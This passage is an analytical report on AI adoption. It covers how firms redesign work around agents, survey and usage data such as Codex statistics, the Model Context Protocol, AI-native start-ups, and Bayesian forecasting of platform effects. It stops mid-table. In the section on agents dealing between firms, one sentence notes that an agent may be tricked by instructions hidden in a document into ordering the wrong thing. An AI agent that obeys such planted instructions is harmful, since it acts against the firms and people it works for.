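Suppose a company sells invoicing software and a customer asks for an export feature. A product manager spends one day describing it, and a programmer spends three days writing the code. A colleague's review takes two days, testing takes two more, and the feature waits two days for the next scheduled release. The whole process takes ten days.

Suppose a feature takes ten days, three of them programming. If an AI assistant cuts the programming to one day, the feature takes eight days, a saving of 20%. Even instant programming would save only 30%. This is the cost-share benchmark applied to time instead of money. The real saving could be smaller, because faster programmers send more code to the same reviewers, so code waits longer for review.

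The company could redesign the procedure instead. On the first day, the product manager and the programmer write the description together, along with automatic tests that the feature must pass. Overnight, several AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, each write and test a version. On the second day the programmer reviews the versions that passed, and on the third the company releases the best one. This saves 70% of the time, more than twice what the company could have saved under the old procedure even if programming took no time. The tests are now written at the start, the programmer reviews agents' work instead of a colleague's, and the feature no longer waits for a scheduled release.

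A company designed around agents might not have separate programming and testing departments. One person could handle everything from request to release for a group of customers, and could offer each customer a different version because extra versions cost little to make. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes a teaching case about Gamma, a company where a single product manager can release features continuously without an engineering team. Teachers choose cases that worked, so this example doesn't show how often the approach succeeds.

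Redrawn procedures are probably most common in software. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, an analysis of its business customers in June 2026, many developers no longer write code by hand and instead spend their time setting up tasks, directing agents and reviewing results. OpenAI sells these agents and does not say how many developers work this way. But outsiders could check the claim, because the systems that store a company's code record who wrote each change, who approved it and how long it waited.

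### Computers and workplace organization in the 1990s

Economists faced a similar problem with computers. Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) matched records of computer use at several hundred large American firms with a survey of how those firms organized work in the mid-1990s. They asked about specific practices, such as whether workers belonged to self-managing teams and who decided how to do a job.

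Firms that used computers more heavily tended to give workers broader jobs, push decisions down to them and employ more skilled people. Computer use was also associated with higher productivity and more demand for skilled labour in firms that had these practices. The technology and the reorganization seem to have been more valuable in combination than separately.

But the survey recorded each firm's practices only once, so it can't show whether computers led to the new practices or whether well-run firms tended to choose both. It also came almost twenty years after the first mass-market PCs, too late to serve as an early signal. Its questions are still a good model for AI, because managers can say who approves a purchase more reliably than whether their firm has "transformed".

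### What firms report about AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses the most detailed official evidence, which comes from the Census Bureau's longer questionnaire. About 117,000 businesses reported on their use of AI in 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service, and on the tasks for which their workers used it.

Most firms that used AI used it narrowly, and 57% used it in three or fewer functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Firms were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing. Workers used generative AI mainly for writing or editing (85%), looking up information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

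Among firms using AI, 66% said it only helped people with their existing tasks. That leaves at most about a third of users, or about 6% of all firms if that share applies to the 18% that used AI in a business function. Even among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number, and 2% of firms reported a fall in employment because of AI. Most firms using AI seem to have added it to unchanged procedures, although AI can help with an existing task even when the procedure around it has changed. The programmer in the invoicing example, for instance, might well say that AI helps with existing work.

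One result suggests the distinction between the levels matters. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts after allowing for the other two factors. This would make sense if writing emails faster leaves a department unchanged, while redesigning its procedures reduces the number of people it needs. But firms that were already cutting jobs may have looked harder for uses of AI, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

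The questionnaire also covered training, workflow adjustments and investment in new technology, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Such answers are easy to overinterpret, because a "workflow adjustment" could be a department rebuilt around agents or a new rule that someone must read AI drafts before they go out. Managers who have announced a redesign to their board may also be reluctant to report a smaller change.

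There is little direct evidence on how often managers exaggerate in this way, but exaggeration would not have to be common to distort a survey. Suppose that 5% of firms have really redrawn a major procedure and all of them say so. If one in five of the other firms also reports a small change as redesign, 24% of firms will report redesign (5% + 20% × 95%), and about four in five of those reports will be wrong. The total could also rise from year to year just because "redesign" had become a fashionable word.

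Managers can miss changes as well. The Census researchers found that 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, while 18% used it in a business function, so some of this use happened without a formal decision by the firm. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany for *Low Barriers, High Stakes* and found that 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. Some employees had tools from their employer, and others had started on their own. The researchers suggest that widespread informal use can coexist with small productivity effects when firms have not integrated AI into their work.

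A better survey would ask which steps the firm dropped in the past year, who now approves the result, and how many people report to each manager. It would also ask employees the same questions, since they know whether the new procedure is used in practice, and survey the same firms again a year later.

### Firms that had already reorganized once

If reorganizing is slow and expensive, firms that recently reorganized for another reason should find AI easier to adopt. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested this with the shift to remote work during the pandemic, using nearly all US online job advertisements from January 2017 to September 2024.

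Technically minded firms may favour both remote work and AI, so simply comparing firms would be misleading. Schubert instead used the pressure firms faced from competitors for the same workers. If other local employers offered remote work, a firm had to offer more of it too, whatever it thought of AI. Raising the remote share of a firm's advertisements by 10 percentage points in 2021–22 increased the share that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24 by about 0.4 points. Comparing occupations within the same firm gave an increase of 0.7 points. Using local commuting times, which also affected how much workers wanted to work from home, gave similar results.

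Remote work also led firms to hire for more technical and managerial skills, and among firms with the same potential to use AI, those with these skills adopted it faster. In calls with investors, companies linked remote work to spending on data systems, cloud access and security, which they later described as useful for AI. Hidden investment in one technology may therefore help firms adopt the next.

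The study has two main weaknesses. First, competitors that offered remote work may also have been early to hire for AI, which could push a firm to do the same even if remote work had no effect, although Schubert controls for industry and for firms' earlier technical skills. Second, job advertisements show only what firms say they want from new staff, and a firm can ask every applicant for "experience with AI tools" without changing its procedures. The data also end in September 2024, before agents were in wide use.

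Schubert's results also make the hiring mix harder to interpret. Established firms that hired more managers adopted AI faster, but *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) reports that start-ups built on AI have about 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level workers than comparable start-ups. Both patterns could be signs of reorganization, since an established firm may need extra managers to carry out a change that a start-up doesn't have to make. A forecaster who counts managers should therefore treat established firms and start-ups separately.

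### From chat to agents

Usage records avoid the problem of what managers choose to report. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 for programming and which people now also use to draft documents and analyse data. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on it, while Codex can open files, run programs and return a finished piece of work. The study compares people with personal accounts, outside organizations and OpenAI's own staff in June 2026:

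| Measure | Personal accounts | Organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past four weeks | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text produced by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" (saved instructions for a repeated job) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

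In outside organizations, Codex produced most of the text, but fewer than one user in five had tried it recently. Agents generate a lot of text, so a few heavy users can dominate the total. Engineers in these organizations produced 88.3% of their combined text with Codex, while the average engineer produced 26.8% of their own text with it.

Running several agents at once is a better sign that work has been reorganized, because it means someone is dividing up tasks and checking results. About a third of organizations' Codex users did so in the week studied. Codex users were 17.3% of all active users, so at most about 6% of the people using OpenAI's products in these organizations ran agents in parallel, and many of them ran only two.

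People quickly began giving AI larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of a sample of personal OpenAI users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI system estimated these times from the text of each request. The sample covered only 0.1% of personal accounts, all from people who let OpenAI train on their data. Users who send more requests are also more likely to send at least one large one. But these problems alone can't explain a twelvefold rise in five months, and handing over a full day's work is closer to reorganizing work around AI than asking for a paragraph is.

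OpenAI seems to have gone much further. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April they produced about 20% of their AI text with it, and within another month about 75%. More than a quarter of OpenAI's Codex users ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week studied. The company organized training sessions, and its staff faced no limits on use. Like the Edison works at Schenectady, OpenAI makes the technology it adopted, so its experience shows what is technically possible in an office but is weak evidence about whether a firm with no AI to sell would find such use worth paying for.

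Johnston and colleagues argue that reorganization could spread faster this time, because an office can try a new workflow cheaply while a factory had to rebuild its plant. That seems right for one person's work but less clear for procedures that involve several departments, which have to agree on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. The research they review points to this limit. In one field experiment, workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, but the amount and mix of their tasks hardly changed. Other studies found that the gains are largest when AI can carry out several consecutive steps, and that human steps later in the process limit final output.

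Differences between firms are growing. OpenAI reports that the top 10% of its business customers by text produced per user generated 8.3 times as much per user as typical customers in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI ranks customers again each month by this measure, so the same firms aren't necessarily pulling ahead. The gap in the use of skills, which are saved procedures, is more informative. In the leading firms, 19% of weekly users used skills, compared with 3% in typical firms.

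These figures, like the message counts of Chatterji and colleagues, do not measure whether a firm has changed who approves work or removed a step from a process. For example, a programmer with four agents may still wait two days for a colleague's review.

### A trial of showing firms how to reorganize

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a randomized trial of 515 young, fast-growing companies in a start-up programme run by the business school INSEAD. Every company received about $25,000 in credits and tools, access to leading AI models and three hours of technical training a week. The researchers randomly assigned 255 companies to weekly one-hour workshops on how other firms had reorganized production around AI. The other 260 spent that hour on standard entrepreneurship lessons.

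Over ten weeks, the companies in the AI workshops found 2.7 (44%) more uses for AI than the others. Both groups used it about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages. The extra uses were in product development, strategy and running the business, where a firm has to change how it works to benefit. These companies also completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers, which implies a rise from about 61% to 72%. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They asked investors for about $220,000 (39.5%) less and did not plan to hire more people.

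*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services start-up that replaced the usual sequence of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff with linked AI modules.

Both groups had the same tools and technical training, so the difference must come from the workshops. The trial is therefore better evidence than any survey for the idea that knowing how to reorganize is scarce and valuable. Detroit Edison's engineers sold factories much the same knowledge in 1905. However, the trial did not assign firms to reorganize, and it counted uses of AI, not dropped steps or changed reviews. The workshops may have helped partly by giving founders better ideas about products and pricing.

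The revenue result is the most striking but the least secure. Only about a third of the companies had any revenue at the start, and the gains were concentrated in the top tenth, about 25 companies in a group of 255. Buteau also reports an estimated 26% increase in revenue for each extra use of AI, but this is the same result expressed per use, since 26% compounded over 2.7 uses multiplies revenue by nearly 1.9. The per-use estimate is also valid only if the workshops affected revenue only by increasing the number of uses.

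Founders reported their own progress each week. Independent reviewers checked the reported uses and removed duplicates, but nobody measured the quality of the work. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the study, describes a company that used an AI agent to draft plans for clinical trials, apparently without an expert to check them. An error in those plans might not come to light for months, well after the ten-week study had ended. The study also gives little idea of how long the same change would take at an established firm. A founder can change a three-person company over a weekend, but an insurer has departments, contracts and regulators to consider.

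### Reorganization between firms

The shipping container's largest effects came from changes in how firms worked with each other. The equivalent for AI would be agents that deal directly with other companies' software, so that work moves between firms. This requires shared interfaces.

The best-known shared interface between AI applications and other services is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024. A company that offers, say, a calendar service sets up a small program called a server, which lists the available actions and describes each in plain language. Any AI application that supports the protocol can read the list and request an action. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services takes up to 1,000 separate connectors (10 × 100) without a shared interface, but only 110 implementations (10 + 100) with one, because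 each application and each service needs to support the protocol only once.

OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, although both compete with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The engineers who already maintained the protocol kept control of technical changes. At the time Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits that developers use to build with it. These figures are a poor guide to how much the protocol is used, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly and a public server may have no regular users.

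One important similarity with the container is that Anthropic gave up sole control of an interface that was worth more if competitors used it, as McLean had done with Sea-Land's corner-fitting patents. In both cases, customers then had less reason to worry about being tied to one supplier.

Adopting the protocol signals less commitment than adopting the container standards did, because firms did not have to rebuild their equipment for it. A programmer can connect a service to the protocol in days, so a firm risks very little by adopting it. Its main backers are also all technology companies, while the container standards needed the agreement of several industries.

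A crane driver can move a container without knowing what is in it, but a company that receives a request from an outside agent has to know what the request means and whether to trust it. Someone may have tricked the agent with instructions hidden in a document, or the agent may order the wrong thing. The protocol includes a way to check permissions, but it can't settle who pays for a mistake. Firms would have to agree on that in contracts, or find an insurer willing to cover it, as container operators did in 1968.

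Frequent use of AI agents between firms would not prove that the firms had reorganized. Companies have exchanged orders and invoices in standard electronic formats since the 1970s, and a shop whose agent sends its wholesaler the same weekly order an employee used to send has saved some typing. A task has moved from one firm to the other if the wholesaler's agent reads the shop's sales and decides what to deliver, and the shop no longer employs a buyer. A useful count would cover orders, claims or bookings that agents complete with no employee involved on either side, and the tasks that firms stop doing for themselves as a result.

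No public series counts these. The nearest figures are for plugins, which package instructions and software connections for Codex and can include settings for the protocol. In June 2026, 21% of weekly users at OpenAI's leading business customers used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical ones. Most plugin connections probably lead to a firm's own documents, sales records and spreadsheets, so plugin use is better evidence of change inside firms than between them.

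## Counting new firms and new kinds of firm

A cost reducer could increase the number of firms without creating new kinds of firm. If AI makes it cheaper to build a website, keep accounts and write advertisements, more people will open bakeries and design studios, but most of these will work the way existing ones do. A new kind of firm is one that could not have existed without the technology, such as a container leasing company. It is stronger evidence of a platform because someone has built a business on the technology and found customers for it.

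New kinds of firm are also harder to count. US statistical agencies assign each business to an industry on a standard list, which the government revises every five years, and a firm that fits nowhere goes into the nearest old category. The list had no category named after computing infrastructure until 2022, sixteen years after Amazon began renting out computing power. Revisions also make it harder to compare data across years. Gallacher (2026) notes in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* that the 2022 revision renamed or merged eight categories in retail and information, which drop out of any comparison that does not convert the codes. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) add in *Prompted to Start* that the list suits mature industries and groups innovative start-ups into a handful of categories.

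### New firms in the computing era

Computers are the best measured precedent. Esposito and Zhang used Census records of firms' ages to follow American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later. These firms had 2.6 million employees in 1978 and 45.7 million in 1998, or 42% of payroll employment. Firms founded before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs over the same period.

Ordinary turnover would have produced much the same result, so this does not show that computers created the new firms. New firms added about 2.8 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, and the firms that entered in a typical year still had about 80% of their original jobs five years later. Twenty-one years of entry at that pace gives about 47 million jobs (21 × 2.8 million × 80%), close to the actual figure. The share of payroll jobs at firms in their first year also fell, from 3.6% in 1978 to 2.6% in 1998, so counting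 jobs at new firms would not have revealed that computers were a platform.

Comparing industries is more informative. Esposito and Zhang scored 84 industries by how closely the automation patents of the 1980s matched the jobs people did in them in 1980. The table compares an industry one standard deviation above the average score with an average one. The figures are percentages of the industry's 1978 employment, with standard errors in brackets:

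| Extra change in employment since 1978 | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −5.0 (1.8) | −9.4 (6.6) |
| Firms that entered in 1977 or later | +0.8 (1.3) | +5.9 (7.2) |

The losses at older firms appeared early and were clearest in 1982 and 1983. The gains at newer firms built up later but were not statistically significant in any year, and in 1998 the standard error was larger than the gain. Esposito and Zhang call these gains suggestive, not precise. The early losses also coincided with a deep recession, which may have hit the exposed industries harder for other reasons. Nobody could have made this table in 1982, because its scores use patents from the whole decade.

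New kinds of work are no easier to count than new kinds of firm, and two studies disagree on whether their share of American employment rose or fell between 1990 and 2000. In one, which Esposito and Zhang cite, job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of employment in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000. That rise would suggest a late surge of new work, 23 years after the first mass-market PCs. The other study, which compared different lists of titles, found a fall from 8.2% to 4.4%.

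### Business applications

If AI encourages people to start firms, the effect should appear first in applications for a tax number, which every American employer needs. In *Starting Up AI*, Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas (2024) used the text of applications from 2004 to 2023 to find businesses that planned to develop AI or use it in what they sold. The annual number of these applications was stable until 2011, began to rise in 2012, and jumped in 2023. AI applicants were more likely than others to become employers. Their businesses had higher revenue and paid higher wages, but were less likely to survive.

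This method does not depend on industry codes and gives monthly figures, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2024). Its main weakness is that it relies on applicants' own descriptions. After ChatGPT's release, a consultant starting a marketing agency had a reason to call it an AI marketing agency. The data also end about a year after the release, so the survival figures mostly describe an earlier generation of AI firms.

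Gallacher compared applications across 19 broad sectors without using their text. Between October 2022 and March 2026, applications rose by 46% in professional services, which are highly exposed to AI, and by 7% in construction, which is not. Each extra point on an AI exposure index, which runs from about −2 for agriculture to +2 for finance, was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth. The link became persistent only in the spring of 2024 and has strengthened since.

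The link between AI exposure and growth in business applications is uncertain. Applications in finance, the most exposed sector, grew by only 6.7%, slightly less than in construction. When Gallacher split the economy into 83 smaller industries, the link disappeared unless larger industries counted for more. Remote work also encouraged people to start office-based businesses during the pandemic, and office-based industries are also exposed to AI.

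Most business applications never lead to a firm with employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* for October 2026 lists 501,609 applications and projects that 27,867 of them, fewer than 6%, will lead to businesses with employees within a year. Gallacher found that total applications surged after 2024 while applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell. People may be using AI to run businesses alone, or more people may be registering side businesses that will never become significant.

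### Firms that opened

Two studies of firm formation that go beyond business filings find a clear rise. Marchesi and Tang's *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* compares industries where AI can help a great deal and industries where it can't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The first results ran only to the third quarter of 2023. A 2026 version scores industries by how well AI can support the tasks of starting a firm, and finds that formation rose by more than 10% in the more suitable industries. The increase was concentrated where founders need to experiment, and the new firms were more likely to survive and grow.

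The main difficulty is separating founders' use of AI from everything else that happened in those industries. Esposito and Zhang found that the founding scores correlated at 0.77 with a standard measure of how exposed an industry's ordinary jobs are to AI. Cheaper experiments are also a cost saving, so if they led to more firms, that would be good for the economy, but a cost reducer could have the same effect.

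Bena and colleagues measured each industry's exposure to generative AI by matching the tasks people gave Claude to occupations and then to industries. They counted new firms from 2020 to 2024 in a commercial database of American businesses. After generative AI became widely available, the number of new firms rose by over 20% more in industries with above-median exposure than in the others. More than half of industries had no measured exposure, so the comparison is roughly between industries with some exposure and those with none.

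In the official application data, Bena and colleagues found a difference of only 3.8%. Those data cover about twenty broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed and unexposed industries, and that would shrink the measured effect. The 20% figure is also open to doubt, because the Claude conversations date from December 2024, two years after the boom in AI start-ups began, and the start-ups' own use of Claude may have helped to make their industries look exposed. This is less worrying because Bena and colleagues' ranking of industries agrees fairly well with two older measures.

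*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used Chinese company registrations up to the end of 2024 to compare small areas that had more AI expertise before ChatGPT with areas that had less. Areas with more expertise gained many more new firms, and these additional firms made up 6% of all new firms in the country. All of the increase came from small firms, while fewer large ones entered. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so its release may have affected firm creation partly by drawing attention and money to AI. Chen, who discussed the paper at a conference, asked for evidence on survival and growth and wondered whether the increase might be "just a gold rush".

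### Start-ups built on AI

The way new firms organize themselves bears more directly on whether they are a new kind of firm. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* describes a study by Kim and Koning of "AI-native" firms, meaning firms built around AI. The study covered nearly 2,900 start-ups that joined the Y Combinator start-up programme between 2020 and 2024, and a larger group with venture capital. In the Y Combinator group, the average AI start-up had about 13 workers, 69% fewer than the average of 42 at other start-ups. The gap shrank to about 25% when the researchers compared firms in the same industry and intake. In the larger group, it was 12%.

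The AI firms had a larger share of engineers, and their hierarchies were flatter by half a level of seniority. Firms that built AI into their products had about ten fewer staff than comparable firms, but firms whose job advertisements named AI coding tools were no smaller than others after allowing for other differences. This pattern fits a new kind of firm better than an ordinary firm with faster programmers.

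Kim and Koning stress that these are correlations. Founders who prefer small teams may also prefer AI products. They interpret similar valuations with fewer staff as more value created per employee, but valuations reflect investors' hopes rather than a company's output. In the larger group, AI firms had 76% higher valuations per employee. If total valuations were equal, a 12% smaller workforce would raise valuation per employee by only about 14%, so investors must also have valued the AI firms more highly overall.

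Other studies also find that new firms are smaller, but their estimates differ. Bena and colleagues estimate that start-ups in exposed industries have about 25% fewer employees than they otherwise would. *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, an analysis by the payroll company Gusto, finds that firms founded in 2024 in industries suited to AI had about 6% fewer employees after a year than similar firms founded in 2023. The smaller gap is not surprising, because Gusto's customers include many ordinary small businesses and the comparison is with firms founded only a year earlier.

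### Payrolls

New firms should show up in payroll data last, and so far there is no clear link there between new firms and exposure to AI. Esposito and Zhang used official data on jobs at establishments (individual workplaces) in 72 industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. New establishments added jobs equal to 16.2% of 2019 employment in the average industry. In an industry one standard deviation more exposed to large language models, the figure was 0.24 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.91. Job losses at existing establishments were 1.09 points larger, with a standard error of 1.85. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

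The test could easily miss a real effect. Bena and colleagues estimate that employment in very young firms rose by 7% in exposed industries. If job gains at new establishments rose by the same proportion, the effect would be about 1.1 points (7% of 16.2), well within the margin of error. In Esposito and Zhang's model, if AI's improvements spread over seven years, total hours of paid work would fall by at most about 0.2%, which is also too small for these data to detect. They acknowledge that the figures would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

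The test makes a sudden, large effect unlikely. In the model, an immediate 50% improvement in AI's efficiency would cut paid hours by about 4.6%, and no drop close to that size has happened.

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that existing start-ups whose tasks were more exposed to AI reduced employment within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mostly in junior roles. New firms made up for the losses, so total employment did not change. The computing era also had early job losses, but this time the losses and gains came much closer together.

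### Candidates for a new kind of firm

Bena and colleagues come closest to counting new kinds of firm. They used AI tools to read start-ups' websites and company profiles, and identified as AI-native those whose products depend on generative AI. Among start-ups with enough evidence to judge, 15.6% qualified, and 42.8% of those founded in 2023 or later. They sorted the AI-native start-ups by what they offer:

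| What the start-up offers | Share of AI-native start-ups |
|---|---|
| AI products for a particular industry or workflow | 57.0% |
| Software that combines a language model with much of the firm's own work | 19.1% |
| Tools for building with AI | 10.0% |
| Autonomous agents | 9.6% |
| Platforms for generating content | 1.8% |
| Core models, infrastructure or data | 1.3% |
| Thin "wrappers", which add little to someone else's model | 1.2% |

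More than half make products for a particular industry or workflow. That is encouraging because it suggests they have customers in older industries, which cryptocurrency exchanges mostly lacked. But the table counts only companies, so it can't show whether hospitals or builders are paying for these products. The start-ups with enough evidence also had working websites and public profiles, which AI companies may be better than others at maintaining.

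Companies that sell completed work instead of software are probably the strongest candidates for a new kind of firm. Invoicing software helps a customer's staff send invoices, whereas these companies send the invoices and collect the money themselves. HCAMag describes one of Kim and Koning's examples, FazeShift, where ten people do invoicing and collection work that would usually need a much larger staff. Collection agencies have long sold the same service, so the new part is how few people it takes. The customer may still reorganize, since it no longer needs a department for the task.

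The closest figure for companies that sell finished work is the 9.6% of AI-native start-ups that make autonomous agents, but it is a poor match. An agent company may charge a monthly fee for software, and a company that sells finished work may not advertise that it uses agents. A proper count would classify companies by what customers pay for, such as a resolved complaint or a completed tax return, and by whether the supplier bears the cost of mistakes.

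The evidence on very small companies with large revenue is only anecdotal. The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025) describes start-ups that give customer service, scheduling and prototyping to AI, and reports that a Microsoft executive has been studying such firms, but it does not count them. Official data are too broad to help. Esposito and Zhang report that the United States had 30.4 million businesses without employees in 2023, with average receipts of $57,600, so most of them are not tiny companies with millions in sales. Their number grew by 5.1% in 2024, nearly twice the usual rate, but the data don't show whether AI was the reason, and the Census Bureau did not publish the 2024 figures until September 2026. A count of businesses with fewer than ten workers and more than, say, $10 million in revenue would be much more useful.

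Sellers of computing capacity have large revenues and resemble the central power stations of the 1880s. CoreWeave, for example, began by mining cryptocurrency and now rents out AI chips. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so CoreWeave was mainly serving the companies that build AI, not older industries. No official series counts such firms, because the industry code groups them with web hosting and data processing. In Bena and colleagues' figures, they make up at most 1.3% of AI-native start-ups, which is the share in the category that includes infrastructure. Some established sellers, including CoreWeave, are too old to appear in those figures.

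### Relabelled firms, fashion and resold models

Some of the firms in these counts will not be new in any useful sense. The simplest case is relabelling, where a start-up that sold scheduling software in 2021 adds a chatbot and calls itself an AI company. Methods based on website text can't easily distinguish it from a company founded to do something new. Researchers could compare archived versions of the websites to see which firms changed their product and which changed only the description.

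Investor fashion can also inflate the count. Gupta and colleagues found that investors shifted towards smaller, more frequent investments after ChatGPT, which increased the number of new firms. There is some evidence that fashion isn't the whole explanation. Bena and colleagues found that AI-related entry spread into regions with little venture capital, and that the new firms' founders were more likely to emphasize technical skills than fundraising skills.

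Cheap AI tools also increase the number of attempts to start a business. *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present and rank new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of people working alone, but teams still dominated the top ranks. User rankings are a rough measure of quality, but the result suggests that counting launches would greatly overstate the number of new businesses that matter.

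Start-ups that only resell a model, called thin wrappers, are the hardest to identify. They make up 1.2% of Bena and colleagues' AI-native start-ups, but that figure is probably too low, since few companies would describe themselves that way on their websites. By a separate measure, 43.8% of the start-ups depend heavily on outside models for their main product, 51.0% make substantial use of them, and 5.2% depend on them little.

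A firm that depends on another company's AI model can still be evidence of a platform technology. Factories that bought power from a utility depended on it completely, and many redesigned their work around it. The test is whether customers would stay if the model's supplier offered the same feature. Researchers could record which start-ups sell a product that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google later adds to its own products, and how many of those start-ups still have paying customers a year later.

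## Turning the signals into a forecast

Evidence on spending, redesign and new firms becomes a forecast only when someone decides how far it should change the odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, does this in one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears with platforms as with other technologies. Choosing the numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic.

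### The procedure

A forecaster should begin by defining the outcome and the date, because "AI will be a platform" is too vague to check. For example, a survey could be used to check whether, by the end of 2032, at least a quarter of American firms with 250 or more employees have dropped or merged steps in a major procedure because of AI. Fixing the wording in advance stops the forecaster from adjusting it later to fit events.

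The next step is to set a prior, the probability before looking at the signals. It should come from a reference class, a group of similar technologies with known outcomes. The prior depends heavily on the class chosen. Two of the six historical technologies compared earlier became platforms, but electricity and the container are on that list because they succeeded. Among all patented inventions, the share would be tiny. The 21 technologies that Goldfarb and colleagues took from Gartner's list would be a fairer class, but it is too soon to know how many will become platforms. If every technology in the class was heavily publicized, publicity can't also count as evidence.

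The forecaster then gives each signal a likelihood ratio for its presence, and should give it another for its absence. If a signal appears in 90% of platforms and 30% of other technologies, seeing it triples the odds that a technology is a platform. Not finding it after a proper search divides those odds by seven, because the signal is missing from 10% of platforms and 70% of other technologies. That would lower a forecast of 20% to about 3%.

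Multiplying the signals' ratios is valid only if the signals are independent given the outcome, which they rarely are. For example, cheap finance can raise investment, the number of start-ups and the number of job advertisements, whether or not the technology is a platform, so a forecaster who treats these as three separate signals counts cheap finance three times. Forecasters can correct for this by grouping signals that could share a cause and shrinking their combined ratio toward 1.

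Finally, the forecaster writes down which future observations would change the forecast, by how much and when.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe AI or any other real technology. Suppose that the prior is 20% and that an observer has found three signals:

| Signal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Firms redesign work across departments | 3 |
| Buyers pay more than the cheapest way to do the old job | 2 |
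| New types of firm serve older industries | 2 |
| Combined, if the signals are independent | 12 |

The prior odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 12 gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75%.

If the signals largely repeat one another, a rule of thumb is to use the square root of the combined ratio. This gives a ratio of about 3.5, odds of 0.87 and a probability of 46%. That ratio is only slightly above the strongest signal's own, so the other two signals add almost nothing.

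The prior matters as much as the correction. With a combined likelihood ratio of 12, a prior of 5% gives a posterior of 39%, and a prior of one in three gives 86%.

Six historical cases are too few to estimate the ratios precisely. A signal that appeared in both successful platforms and in one of the four comparison cases has observed frequencies of 100% and 25%, which suggests a ratio of 4. But if every frequency was equally likely before looking at the cases, there is a 90% chance that the true ratio lies between about 0.9 and 10. Starting from a probability of 20%, that one signal could justify any forecast from 18% to 71%.

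Hindsight adds to the uncertainty. Redesign separates the historical cases well only on the condition that it crosses boundaries between firms or departments, and that condition came from studying the same cases. Forecasters who use it should assume a ratio well below what the cases suggest until it has worked on technologies that weren't used to choose it.

### The limit of these signals

Forecasters can learn to tell platforms from cost reducers by studying electricity and the shipping container. Neither was transformative, though, so they offer almost no help in telling an effect as large as electricity's from a transformative one.

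Splitting the 20% prior in two makes the problem visible. Suppose, again for illustration, that an electricity-sized effect has a prior of 18% and a transformative effect 2%. If heavy complementary investment and redesign are 12 times as common in either case as with a cost reducer, the result is:

| Outcome | Prior | After the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reducer or failure | 80% | 25% |
| Electricity-sized platform | 18% | 67.5% |
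| Transformative impact | 2% | 7.5% |

The chance of transformative impact has nearly quadrupled, but only because the cost-reducer outcome has become less likely. An electricity-sized effect is still nine times as likely as a transformative one, so more signals of this kind can't raise the chance of transformative impact above 10%. Going above 10% would take evidence that would be more common before a transformation than before an electricity-sized effect.

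### Tests for accelerating growth

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed tests of whether computing was about to cause explosive growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2017), he argues that the answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour. If firms can't easily replace people, human work becomes the bottleneck and faster computers eventually make little difference. If they can, they spend a growing share of their money on computing, and growth speeds up because computing can help produce more computing.

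In Nordhaus's simulation, computing capital improves by 10% a year and substitutes fairly easily for labour. Growth stays unremarkable for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at roughly the point where owners of capital receive 80% of all income. Nordhaus then looked for early signs of this in American data up to about 2015:

| Sign of approaching acceleration | What Nordhaus found | Result |
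|---|---|---|
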